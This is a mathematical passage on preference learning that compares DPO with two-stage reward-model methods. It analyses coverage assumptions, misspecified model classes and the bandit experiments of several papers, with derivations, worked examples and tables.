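Setting $\beta=0$ removes the penalty that developers rely on. With $\beta>0$, the middle bracket in the proof can be as large as $\beta$ times the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the listed states. If $\pi^\star$ always gives one best response and the reference policy gives that response probability $e^{-50}$, which is easily possible for a paragraph of text, the divergence is 50. At $\beta=0.1$ the extra term is 5, again on a scale where the gap cannot exceed 1. *Provably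 Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) handles a similar term by shrinking $\beta$ as $1/\sqrt n$, so the term goes to zero as the number of comparisons $n$ grows.

### Whether the second bound applies to DPO

Li and colleagues prove the bound with $\varepsilon_a$ for a surrogate that maximises the learned reward over the recorded actions. As printed, the surrogate's reward term sums $\hat r(s_i,a)$ over those actions and does not contain the policy, so at $\beta=0$ every policy maximises the surrogate. The proof needs a reward term that depends on the policy, for instance one that weights each $\hat r(s_i,a)$ by $\pi(a\mid s_i)$.

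The result does not carry over to the DPO loss under either reading. At $\beta=0$, the DPO loss equals $\log 2$ for every comparison under every policy, so there is no learned policy to which the bound could apply. At positive $\beta$, DPO minimises a classification loss, which does not ensure that its policy scores at least as well as $\pi^\star$ on the surrogate, as the middle bracket requires.

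An exact identity treats the methods on equal terms and keeps the penalty. Let $J_s(\pi)$ be the true reward at state $s$ minus the KL penalty, and let $\pi_{\hat r}$ be the closed-form optimum for the learned reward $\hat r$. For any comparison policy $\pi$ and learned policy $\hat\pi$,

$$\begin{aligned}J_s(\pi)-J_s(\hat\pi)=\;&\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r-\hat r]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}[\hat r-r]\\&-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\hat r})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\hat r}).\end{aligned}$$

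Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, prove the case $\hat\pi=\pi_{\hat r}$, where the last term is zero. The general case follows by adding and subtracting $\hat r$ and using the closed form. The first term is large when the reward model undervalues what the better policy does, and the second is large when it overvalues what the learned policy does. Xiong and colleagues note that the second term is harder to control statistically, because the reward model's errors and the policy's choice of actions depend on the same data.

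The last term measures how far the policy is from $\pi_{\hat r}$, the policy induced by the reward model. Under RMB-PO with separate parameters for each state, the policy at an unlabelled state is still $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so this term is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_{\hat r})$. RMB-PO+ can reduce it to zero through training. The reward errors remain, and the second error then applies to the actions to which $\hat r$ gives high reward.

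For DPO, $\hat r$ can be the policy's implicit reward. The DPO policy is by construction exactly optimal for this reward in every state, so the last term is always zero, and all of DPO's shortfall at an unlabelled state comes from errors in the implicit reward. In a table-based policy, the implicit reward is zero for every action at such a state, so the error consists of the true reward differences between actions.

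### When the mix of states changes

Another kind of guarantee carries a bound from the states in training to those in use. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* studies *regularised preference optimisation*, which adds to the DPO loss a term that keeps the preferred responses likely. If $d_0$ is the distribution of prompts in training and $d_1$ the distribution in use, define

$$C_\infty=\sup_s\frac{d_1(s)}{d_0(s)}.$$

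Let $g(s)$ be the optimality gap at state $s$. It is never negative, because the best policy is best in every state, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_1}[g(s)]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\!\left[\frac{d_1(s)}{d_0(s)}\,g(s)\right]\le C_\infty\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}[g(s)].$$

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* shows that the average gap on $d_0$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average gap on $d_1$ is at most of order $C_\infty/\sqrt n$, up to the same factors.

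Suppose Portuguese prompts make up 0.1% of the comparisons and 10% of use, and the mix of prompts within each language stays the same. Then $C_\infty=100$. The bound covers the case where all of the policy's shortfall is in Portuguese, where it barely affects the training average. Offsetting this factor by collecting more data in the same proportions would take 10,000 times as many comparisons.

With no Portuguese comparisons at all, $d_0(s)=0$ where $d_1(s)>0$, and the ratio is infinite. The policy may still answer well in Portuguese, but this argument puts no limit on how badly it could do. Nor would it help to swap the supremum for an average. Tang and colleagues bound the effect of reward error by the root-mean-square error on the training distribution, multiplied by a factor for the shift in prompts and one for the shift in the policy's responses. The prompt factor is

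$$C_{\mathrm{prompt}}=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[(d_1(s)/d_0(s))^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

In the example with 0.1% Portuguese, this is about 3.3, much smaller than 100, although it multiplies a different error. It also becomes infinite when the share falls to zero, a case Tang and colleagues rule out by assumption.

The bound also helps in choosing whether to collect more prompts or more comparisons. It limits how far a policy's training score can differ from its true value. With a root-mean-square reward error of 0.1 and a policy whose responses have not shifted, the reward term is 0.33 and the prompt-sampling term is 0.043 for 1,000 prompts. Another 99,000 prompts would remove about 0.04 from a total near 0.37. More comparisons can lower the reward error, and comparisons on prompts closer to those in use also reduce its multiplier. For a fixed number of sampled responses at equal cost,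 the bound is tighter with one response to each of many prompts than with several responses to fewer prompts.

It is hard to check whether a density ratio is finite for real prompts. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* compares its training prompts with those of two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, by projecting 1,536-dimensional embeddings onto two axes. The paper concludes from the overlap that the condition approximately holds. This overlap is weak evidence, because two sets of prompts can overlap in two dimensions and be entirely separate in the other 1,534.

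### Guarantees that rest on the model class

Any guarantee for an omitted region must therefore come from an assumption about how rewards there relate to rewards elsewhere. The same paper has a coefficient that makes this explicit. For a candidate reward $r'$ in a class $\mathcal R$, let $\delta_{r'}$ be its error in the reward difference between two actions. The coefficient is, with a floor of zero,

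$$C(\mathcal R)=\sup_{r'\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\delta_{r'}]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\delta_{r'}^2]}}.$$

The target distribution pairs actions from the policy to be matched with actions from a baseline policy, on the states used for policy training. The coefficient is small if every reward in the class that fits the preference data well is also close to the true reward on the target distribution. A density ratio bounds the coefficient from above, but the coefficient can be finite even when the ratio is infinite.

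In the earlier example with actions A and B, all comparisons had $d=1$. Suppose the reward difference is $\theta\cdot d(s)$ for some unknown $\theta$. An error in the estimated reward difference at $d=1$ then has the same size at $d=-1$, so accurate comparisons at $d=1$ also determine the reward difference at $d=-1$. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward belongs to the class, which comparisons at $d=1$ cannot confirm.

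With several features, the answer depends on the directions that the comparisons explore. Xiong and colleagues take the reward to be linear in known features $\phi(s,a)$, and write $\Delta\phi$ for the difference between the features of the two actions in a comparison. They measure uncertainty about a new pair by

$$\sqrt{\Delta\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\phi},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta\phi_i\Delta\phi_i^\top,$$

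where $\lambda>0$ is a small regularisation constant. If 10,000 comparisons all have $\Delta\phi=(1,0)$ and $\lambda=1$, the uncertainty is about 0.01 for a new pair with difference $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, even in a state that never appeared in the data. For a pair with difference $(0,1)$ it is 1, and it would still be 1 after ten million such comparisons.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) likewise obtains an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, under an assumption about feature coverage. Such results can apply to a Portuguese prompt if its answers differ along features that the English comparisons cover. In a language model, however, the features come from pretraining, and nobody knows whether the true reward is linear in them.

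A developer can also use the uncertainty to make the policy more conservative. Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple of it from the policy's estimated reward, measured relative to the reference policy. Under their linear assumption, the resulting policy has, with high probability, at least the penalised value of the reference, no matter how poor the coverage is. This guarantee holds on average over the states used for policy training, so the policy can still do worse than the reference in one region if gains in another offset the losses.

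### Break-even accuracy at one unlabelled state

A small example shows how good a reward model must be before RMB-PO+ helps. It has one unlabelled state with two actions, whose true rewards are 1 and 0. The reference policy picks each action half the time, and the trained policy has separate parameters for every state. DPO and RMB-PO leave the policy unchanged in this state, so its expected reward stays at 0.5.

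Suppose the reward model ranks the two actions correctly with probability $p$, and scores its favourite higher by a margin $\Delta$, whether or not it is right. RMB-PO+ trains the policy to choose that favourite with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\beta)$. The expected reward is then $p\,\sigma(\Delta/\beta)+(1-p)(1-\sigma(\Delta/\beta))$, so the change from 0.5 is

$$(2p-1)\left(\sigma(\Delta/\beta)-\tfrac12\right).$$

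| Accuracy $p$ | $\Delta/\beta=0.5$ | $\Delta/\beta=2$ | $\Delta/\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| 0.9 | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.40 |

At every $\beta$, the reward model helps if its accuracy $p$ is above one half and hurts if $p$ is below. A smaller $\beta$ makes both effects larger. The relevant $p$ is the reward model's accuracy on unlabelled states of this kind.

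If a reward model's margins differ between its correct and incorrect predictions, its accuracy alone does not determine whether optimising against it raises the expected reward. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, with $\Delta/\beta=0.5$, and wrong 40% of the time, with $\Delta/\beta=4$. The expected reward falls by 0.12 because the policy shifts more when the margin is larger, and here the errors have the larger margin. If $\Delta/\beta$ were instead 4 when the model is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, a model that is right only 40% of the time would raise the expected reward by 0.12.

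The reward model must also be more accurate when the reference policy is better. If the reference already picks the good action 90% of the time and $\Delta/\beta=2$, a correct ranking raises that probability to 98.5% and a wrong one lowers it to 55%. The reward model must then be right about 80% of the time to keep the average at 90%. As $\Delta/\beta$ grows, the required accuracy approaches 90%, the reference policy's own success rate. This matters for language models, which often answer reasonably well before any preference training.

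When states share parameters, DPO also changes the policy at the unlabelled state. If the policy starts from the uniform reference, the same formula gives the effect of this change, with $p$ and $\Delta$ now describing DPO's implicit reward. Comparing DPO with RMB-PO+ at such a state therefore requires measuring, on new prompts, how often each reward ranks the actions correctly and by what margins.

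## When the two methods agree, and what small bandit experiments show

When DPO's implicit reward and the explicit reward model are the same function, DPO, RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ produce the same policy, whichever states are used for training. This case is narrow, but it shows which conditions must fail before unlabelled states can make a difference.

### The agreement result

Suppose that the reward model is linear in known features, $\hat r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_r$, that the policy is a softmax over the same features, and that the reference policy is uniform:

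$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_\pi\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(\phi(s,b)^\top\theta_\pi\big)}.$$

The policy's implicit reward is $\beta\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_\pi$ plus a function of the state, which cancels between two actions in the same state. Write $\Delta\phi_i=\phi(s_i,a_i)-\phi(s_i,a_i')$. The DPO loss and the reward-fitting loss are then

$$-\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(\Delta\phi_i^\top(\beta\theta_\pi)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(\Delta\phi_i^\top\theta_r\big).$$

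These are the same function, with $\beta\theta_\pi$ in place of $\theta_r$. So if the reward fit has a unique solution $\theta_r$, DPO has the unique solution $\theta_\pi=\theta_r/\beta$.

For RMB-PO, the closed-form best policy at a state $s$ is proportional to $\exp(\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_r/\beta)$, which is the softmax policy with $\theta_\pi=\theta_r/\beta$. Since this parameter vector is optimal at every state, it also maximises the sum over any list of states, so with exact optimisation RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ reach the same solution as DPO. The maximiser is unique if the feature differences on the list span the parameter space. A list that includes the compared states meets this condition whenever the reward fit is unique.

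The fit is unique only if the differences $\Delta\phi_i$ span every direction and no parameter vector ranks every comparison correctly. If one did, the loss would keep falling as that vector grew longer. The argument uses a uniform reference only for convenience. It also holds for any other reference after multiplying the exponentials by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$.

The proof does not require the true reward to be linear in the features, so the three methods can agree on a bad policy. In the earlier example with actions A and B, a reward model of the form $\theta_r\cdot d(s)$, fitted to the comparisons at $d=1$, scores B above A at $d=-1$. RMB-PO+ would then train the policy to choose B there, as DPO does. If people prefer A at $d=-1$, all three methods choose the wrong action.

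### The general version, and why practice differs

The two methods can agree without linearity too. Suppose that every reward function in the reward model's class equals the implicit reward of some policy in the policy class, up to a function of the state, and vice versa. Reward fitting and DPO then search the same set of functions for the same maximum, and the policy stage returns the policy that DPO would have found. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They also argue that the policy stage cannot add information about people's preferences, because every score it uses comes from the reward model.

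Yet two-stage methods often do better in practice. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to judging being easier than generating. A fairly simple function may be enough to tell a good summary from a bad one, while the policy that writes good summaries is much more complicated. Reward fitting can find the simple function from limited data, and the second stage then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search the whole policy class. The explanation holds only for tasks where judging is easier, and whether that is true of a given language task has to be tested.

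Unlabelled states carry no information about preferences, but they do show which states occur and how often, which the argument about information leaves out. This knowledge is useful only when the policy class is too small to contain one policy that is best at every state.

### When the policy has to compromise

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, derive a formula for the two-stage policy when $\beta$ is large, so that the policy stays close to the reference. They write it as a natural-gradient step, which amounts to a weighted least-squares regression. If $\theta_0$ are the reference policy's parameters and $g(s,a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$, then

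$$\theta-\theta_0\;\approx\;\frac1\beta\,\arg\min_{w}\sum_{s\in\text{list}}\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\big[\hat r(s,a)-w^\top g(s,a)\big]^2.$$

The policy class determines which features $g$ are available to reproduce the learned reward. If these features can exactly reproduce the reward's differences between actions, every sufficiently varied list gives the same answer, as in the agreement result. Otherwise, the regression fits best in the states that are most common on the list.

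An extreme example has two states, X and Y, and a policy that can't tell them apart, so its log-odds for A over B are $\theta$ in both. In X, A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, and in Y these are swapped. The reference policy is uniform and $\beta=0.1$. 80% of the comparisons come from X, but 80% of the states the policy meets in use are Y. There are enough comparisons to learn the rewards exactly.

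RMB-PO maximises the average learned reward over the compared states, where A is better by 0.6 on average, so it sets $\theta=0.6/0.1=6$. DPO gives almost the same result, $\theta=5.7$. Both policies choose A more than 99% of the time and earn about 0.20 in use. RMB-PO+, given a list of states in the same proportions as in use, sets $\theta=-6$ and earns about 0.80. The gain comes entirely from knowing how common Y is. If the policy had a separate parameter for each state, all three methods would earn more than 0.999.

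### Which model is too small

When the reward class and the policy class differ, DPO and the two-stage method can give different results even on the same states. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out which method does better in each case, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. They measure a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy by that measure.

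| Policy class | Reward class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| contains $\pi^*$ | contains the true reward | both methods find $\pi^*$ |
| too small | contains the true reward | the two-stage method finds the best policy in the class; DPO can fall short |
| contains $\pi^*$ | too small | DPO finds $\pi^*$; the two-stage method can fall short |
| too small | too small | equal if the classes match; otherwise either method can win |

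If only the policy class is too small, the two-stage method recovers the true reward and then maximises the right objective over the available policies. DPO instead minimises a classification loss on pairs, and when no available policy fits all the pairs, the policy with the lowest loss may not have the highest value. If only the reward class is too small, the two-stage method optimises a distorted reward, whereas $\pi^*$ still maximises the DPO likelihood.

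Shi and colleagues also consider *online* DPO, which keeps collecting labels on new responses sampled from the policy as it trains. This doesn't always help when only the policy class is too small, but online DPO can beat both other methods when the policy and reward classes are both too small and match each other.

This analysis uses the same distribution of prompts for both methods throughout, so it compares DPO with RMB-PO on a full supply of labelled states and does not directly measure the effect of unlabelled ones. But "the best policy in the class" means the best on average over the training states. If the policy class is too small, as in the example with X and Y, changing those states can change which policy is best.

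In a language model, either the reward class or the policy class could be the more limited one. Shi and colleagues note that InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion, which suggests that the reward class can be more limited. But the policy has a harder function to represent. A reward model only scores the finished response, while a policy has to weigh each next token by all the continuations that could follow it, and those depend on the reference policy as well as the reward. For two models of the same size, Shi and colleagues therefore expect the policy, rather than the reward model, to fall short.

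Fitting the harder target can also require more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. The DPO policy must also encode what the first token implies for the second, which generally involves all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward-fitting method that looks for a sparse solution has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$. Once $n$ is large enough, no method of fitting the DPO policy can achieve an error below order $d/n$. For $k=10$ and $d=1{,}000$, ignoring constants, $k\log d$ is about 69, compared with 1,000 for $d$. The advantage depends on a sparse reward and a method that exploits it. Shi and colleagues point out that reward fitting and DPO need the same amount of data in the one-step linear model above.

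Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and a linear output. As the theory predicts, the two-stage method beat online DPO with a weak policy and a perfect reward model, and online DPO won with a full policy and a weak reward model. Online DPO also won when both were weakened, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

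Online DPO's win does not carry over directly to fixed preference data, because online DPO, as Shi and colleagues define it, receives labels from the true reward on the policy's new responses, while the two-stage method has only the reward model. A separate experiment gave both methods the same fixed comparisons, between 1,000 and 9,000 of them. As the number fell, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward.

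### A counterexample with three actions

When the policy class is too small, DPO's solution also depends on which pairs people compared. Gopalan and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons, DPO finds the policy whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If no policy in the class predicts every pair correctly, the most frequent pairs have the most influence on the solution.

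One example has a single state and three actions with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, so action 2 is the best. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and chooses the actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy is uniform, with $\theta=0$. Making action 2 more likely requires a negative $\theta$, which makes action 1 less likely relative to action 3. But people prefer action 1 to action 3, so every comparison between those two increases $\theta$ and moves the policy away from the best action.

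The minimum of the DPO loss is easy to compute for any set of counts. The results for $\beta=1$ are as follows.

| Training | $\theta$ | Probability of action 2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only actions 1 and 2 compared | −0.50 | 0.51 | 2.20 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.48 | 2.17 |
| DPO, actions 1 and 3 compared ten times as often as each other pair | 0.40 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
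| DPO, only actions 1 and 3 compared | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.85 |
| two-stage method with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.66 | 2.42 |

DPO starts to favour action 1 over action 2 when the comparison of actions 1 and 3 is more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. More data in the same proportions doesn't help, because the table's figures are already for unlimited data. The reference policy gives every action a probability of one third, but this coverage doesn't help either.

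The two-stage method gives the same result for any counts that let the reward model learn all three rewards. If people never compare action 2 with anything, its reward is unknown and the last row does not apply. The two-stage method is less sensitive to the counts only because its reward class is larger than the policy class. If the reward model were restricted to the form $(\theta,-\theta,0)$, the two methods would agree again, and the two-stage method would make the same errors as DPO.

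The same weighting applies across states, because the general result uses a separate count for each combination of a state and a pair of actions. A prompt that annotators see often can pull shared parameters away from the values that suit a rare prompt. In DPO, these weights come from the preference data, whereas in the policy stage of RMB-PO+ they come from a list that the developer chooses.

Gopalan and colleagues also propose a correction, *AuxDPO*. It adds a free variable to the implicit reward of each recorded response, so that the model can fit the comparisons without distorting the policy. A penalty confines these variables to directions that, close to the reference, would not change the two-stage solution. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3%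 with AuxDPO. On the law questions, it fell from 27.3% to 23.6% with DPO but rose to 34.5% with AuxDPO.

Changing how the policy fits the comparisons can therefore have a large effect on its results for other kinds of prompts. But the experiment did not include a two-stage method, so it does not show that AuxDPO gained by coming closer to the two-stage policy.

### The linear bandit of Li, Xu and Yu

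The experiments of Li and colleagues put DPO, RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ side by side on problems with a known true reward. In their linear problem, the state $s$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the actions are $a=0,1,2,3$, and the reward is

$$r(s,a)=(a+1)\cos(\pi s)+\frac{2}{a+1}\sin(\pi s).$$

The reward model uses the two true features, $(a+1)\cos(\pi s)$ and $\frac{1}{a+1}\sin(\pi s)$, and estimates their weights, which are 1 and 2, from 20 comparisons between actions that a uniform policy picked. In one version of the experiment, the policy uses the same two features. In the other, the sine and cosine are swapped in the policy's features only. RMB-PO trains on the 20 labelled states and RMB-PO+ on 200 unlabelled ones.

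The *neural* problem has ten actions and 50-dimensional states, with each coordinate drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The true reward is a fixed neural network with one hidden layer. The reward model and the policy are separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and each learns its own features. The preference data contains 50 comparisons. The reference policy is uniform in every experiment. The table gives optimality gaps averaged over ten random seeds.

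| Problem | DPO | RMB-PO | RMB-PO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear, shared features | 0.0865 | 0.0688 | 0.0652 |
| linear, different features | 0.4871 | 0.2828 | 0.2685 |
| neural | 0.4353 | 0.3230 | 0.1855 |

RMB-PO+ has the smallest gap in each row. In both linear problems, most of the improvement over DPO comes from switching to RMB-PO, which involves no new states. Adding unlabelled states removes only another 5% of RMB-PO's gap in those problems, compared with 43% of RMB-PO's gap in the neural problem.

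Under the true reward, the best action is always 3 or 0, and it changes from 3 to 0 at $s\approx0.35$. The best policy earns 1.863 on average and a uniform policy earns 0.663, so the linear gaps can be compared with a starting gap of 1.200. With shared features, all three methods close more than 90% of that starting gap. With different features, DPO closes 59% and RMB-PO+ closes 78%.

With shared features, a policy can switch from action 3 to action 0 at the right point. With the different features, a policy that always takes its top-scored action can switch directly from action 3 to action 0 only at $s=0.5$ or later, which is too late. An earlier switch has to pass through actions 2 and 1, which are never the best. The best policy of that kind has a gap of about 0.08.

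In the experiment with different features, the policy class is too small, but the reward class contains the true reward. The theory of Shi and colleagues allows for RMB-PO's lead over DPO in this case. The small policy class cannot account for all of RMB-PO+'s gap of 0.27, because the penalised optimum would have a gap below 0.1 with the true reward, exact optimisation and every state on the list. The rest must come from errors in the reward model or from training that had not converged.

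The gain from unlabelled states may be small because the policy has only two parameters, and 20 states spread over the interval already give a fair idea of the best compromise values for those parameters. Another 180 states refine the average without changing it much.

### Why shared features should have given equal gaps

The row with shared features meets the assumptions of the agreement result. The reference is uniform, the policy and the reward model use the same features, and $\beta$ is 0.01 for all methods. The three gaps should be identical if the reward fit was unique and optimisation was exact, but they are 0.0865, 0.0688 and 0.0652. At the exact optimum, training on further data cannot help a policy with good features, although Li and colleagues take the row as evidence that it helps even such a policy.

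The difference may come from a constraint on the reward fit. Li and colleagues fitted the reward model with a convex optimisation package, and if they limited the size of $\theta_r$, for instance, the solution would differ from DPO's. That could explain why DPO differs from the other two methods, but not why RMB-PO differs from RMB-PO+, since both optimise against the same reward model and so have the same best policy, however that model was constrained.

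Incomplete optimisation could explain both differences. With $\beta=0.01$, the exact solution is $\theta_\pi=100\,\theta_r$. If the reward model learned the true weights, the policy's parameters would have to reach 100 and 200. Li and colleagues trained the policy with AdaGrad, an optimiser that shrinks its steps as gradients accumulate, and used a step size of 0.1. As long as the gradient does not grow, $T$ steps of AdaGrad move a parameter by at most about $0.2\sqrt T$, so moving one from 0 to 200 would take at least a million steps. In 10,000 steps, it would move by at most 20. Li and colleagues do not report the number of steps.

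A policy can do well without parameters of 100 and 200, because its performance depends mostly on their ratio, which sets the state at which the policy switches from action 3 to action 0. The methods find that ratio at different speeds. The DPO loss depends on $\theta_\pi$ only through margins that contain the factor $\beta=0.01$. If training starts from zero, no margin in this problem exceeds 0.2 after 1,000 steps, so the weights on the comparisons have barely changed and the gradient is nearly constant. AdaGrad scales each parameter's step by that parameter's own past gradients, so under a constant gradient it moves both parameters by the same amount.

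If both parameters rise together, DPO's policy has weights in the ratio 1 to 1, while the true ratio is 1 to 2. It then switches at $s\approx0.42$ instead of the correct 0.35. A policy that always takes its top-scored action loses about 0.025 as a result, more than the 0.018 gap between DPO and RMB-PO in the experiment.

RMB-PO gets a correction sooner. Once its policy strongly favours one action in most states, the remaining gradient comes mainly from states near the point where the policy switches actions, and it pushes that switch towards the point where the reward model's preference changes. Few of 20 states lie near that point, so using 200 gives a finer signal there, which would give RMB-PO+ a small further advantage. If this account is right, the three gaps will converge with enough training, which anyone can check using the code Li and colleagues have published.

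The result is still relevant, since developers don't train language models to an exact optimum either. After a given amount of training, DPO can leave a policy further from what its own data support. But the shared-feature experiment is then evidence about the speed of optimisation. It doesn't support the idea that a reward model has learned something about unlabelled states that DPO has not.

### What the neural bandit adds

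The neural problem is closer to the case of interest. The policy network maps 50 inputs to scores for ten actions and has two hidden layers of 64 units, or about 8,000 parameters. RMB-PO trains it on 50 states. A network of that size can learn the action the reward model scores highest at each of those states and still choose a different one at most other states. RMB-PO+ gives the network more examples of the reward model's highest-scoring actions, so the policy follows the reward model more closely at new states. The gap fell from 0.323 with RMB-PO to 0.1855 with RMB-PO+, with no extra comparisons.

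Li and colleagues tested 2, 5 and 10 times as many unlabelled states as comparisons. In the linear problems, this did not change their conclusions. In the neural problem, twice as many was enough to beat RMB-PO, and further increases added little. One would expect this plateau if the reward model's errors soon became the main limit, because unlabelled states help the policy copy the reward model but can't correct it. The reward model had only 50 comparisons across 50 dimensions.

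The plateau could also mean that there was little to copy. If some actions have higher rewards than others in most states, a reward model can learn that from a few dozen comparisons, and a policy can get a fairly small gap by choosing one good action in nearly every state. Comparing the learned policies with the best fixed action would show how much of the gain depends on responding to individual states.

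### Thin sampling or an omitted region

Li and colleagues attribute the error that comes from states to finite sampling from the state distribution, which is uniform in both problems. The labelled states therefore appear to be ordinary draws from the test distribution, and the experiments concern sparse sampling. The sampling is very sparse in the neural problem, where a new state's nearest neighbour among 50 labelled states is typically about four-fifths as far away as the average labelled state.

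In the linear problem, the best action in an omitted region could differ from the best action in the labelled states. Suppose that all comparisons came from states below $s=0.3$, where action 3 is always best. A policy that took action 3 everywhere, which the different features can represent, would make no mistake on any labelled state, but its gap over the full range would be 1.55, worse than the 1.20 of a uniform policy. With enough comparisons below 0.3, the reward model could still learn that action 0 becomes better at 0.35, because the experimenters gave it the two features that generate the true reward. RMB-PO+ could then train the policy to switch.

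## Responses that the preference data do not contain

A language model's state includes the text generated so far, so a policy can start from a prompt like those in the preference data and still reach a state unlike any in the data. The risk grows with the length of the response. If each token has a 0.5% chance of departing from the kind of text in the data, a 200-token response has a 63% chance of departing at least once.

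In the bandit view, which treats the whole response as one action, a response missing from the preference data is a gap in response coverage. Song and colleagues take this view and compare the guarantees of DPO and the two-stage method when some responses are missing. They assume that the recorded responses come from the reference policy, so the data contain no comparisons involving responses that this policy never produces.

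### Global and local coverage

*Global coverage* requires a finite constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$, every response $a$ and every prompt $s$ that can occur,

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}.$$

For any response $a$, some policy always gives $a$, so the reference policy must give every response with probability at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. If a language model gives each token of a 50-token response probability one half, the whole response has probability about $10^{-15}$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{15}$. Xiong and colleagues likewise argue that the usual methods need data spread over all prompts and responses to reach the best policy, and that the number of possible responses makes such coverage extremely hard to achieve.

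*Local coverage* requires the same inequality only for policies near the reference. For each $\varepsilon$, the constant $C_\varepsilon$ bounds the ratio for all policies whose average reverse KL from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$. $C_\varepsilon$ is at most $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

### A policy that fits the data and leaves it

The counterexample of Song and colleagues has one prompt and three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The reference policy never gives $y_3$, so no comparison contains it. Suppose that the reference policy gives the other two equally often, that their rewards are 1 and 0, and that $\beta=1$. The best penalised policy chooses $y_1$ 73% of the time and $y_2$ 27% of the time. A policy that chooses them 7.3% and 2.7% of the time, and $y_3$ the other 90%, has the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared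 responses.

Song and colleagues show that a stricter condition does not remove the problem. They fix the normalising constant and require the implicit reward to match the true reward on the reference policy's responses to within a mean squared error of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}$. A policy can meet this condition by making both covered responses less likely by the factor $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}/\beta}$ and moving the remaining probability to $y_3$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}=0.05$, $y_3$ gets 39% of the probability.

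The reverse KL of such a policy is infinite, so its penalised value is $-\infty$. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty is large but finite.

This result concerns which policies fit the data, and training does not necessarily produce the bad ones. If each response has its own score in a softmax, a DPO step changes only the scores of the two compared responses, not that of $y_3$.

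### What a bounded reward model guarantees

In the two-stage method the penalty applies to whatever the policy samples, including responses absent from the data. Suppose that the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, which developers can ensure by clipping them, and that the policy stage finds the exact optimum $\hat\pi$. Taking the logarithm of the closed form gives, at any state on the training list,

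$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}[\hat r(s,a)]-\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r(s,a)/\beta}\big].$$

By Jensen's inequality the last logarithm is at least $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r(s,a)]/\beta$. The KL is therefore at most the difference between two average scores, divided by $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

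DPO's implicit reward has no such limit, since $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ can be arbitrarily large at a response outside the data. Song and colleagues turn this difference into two performance theorems. With $J$ for the true reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over prompts,

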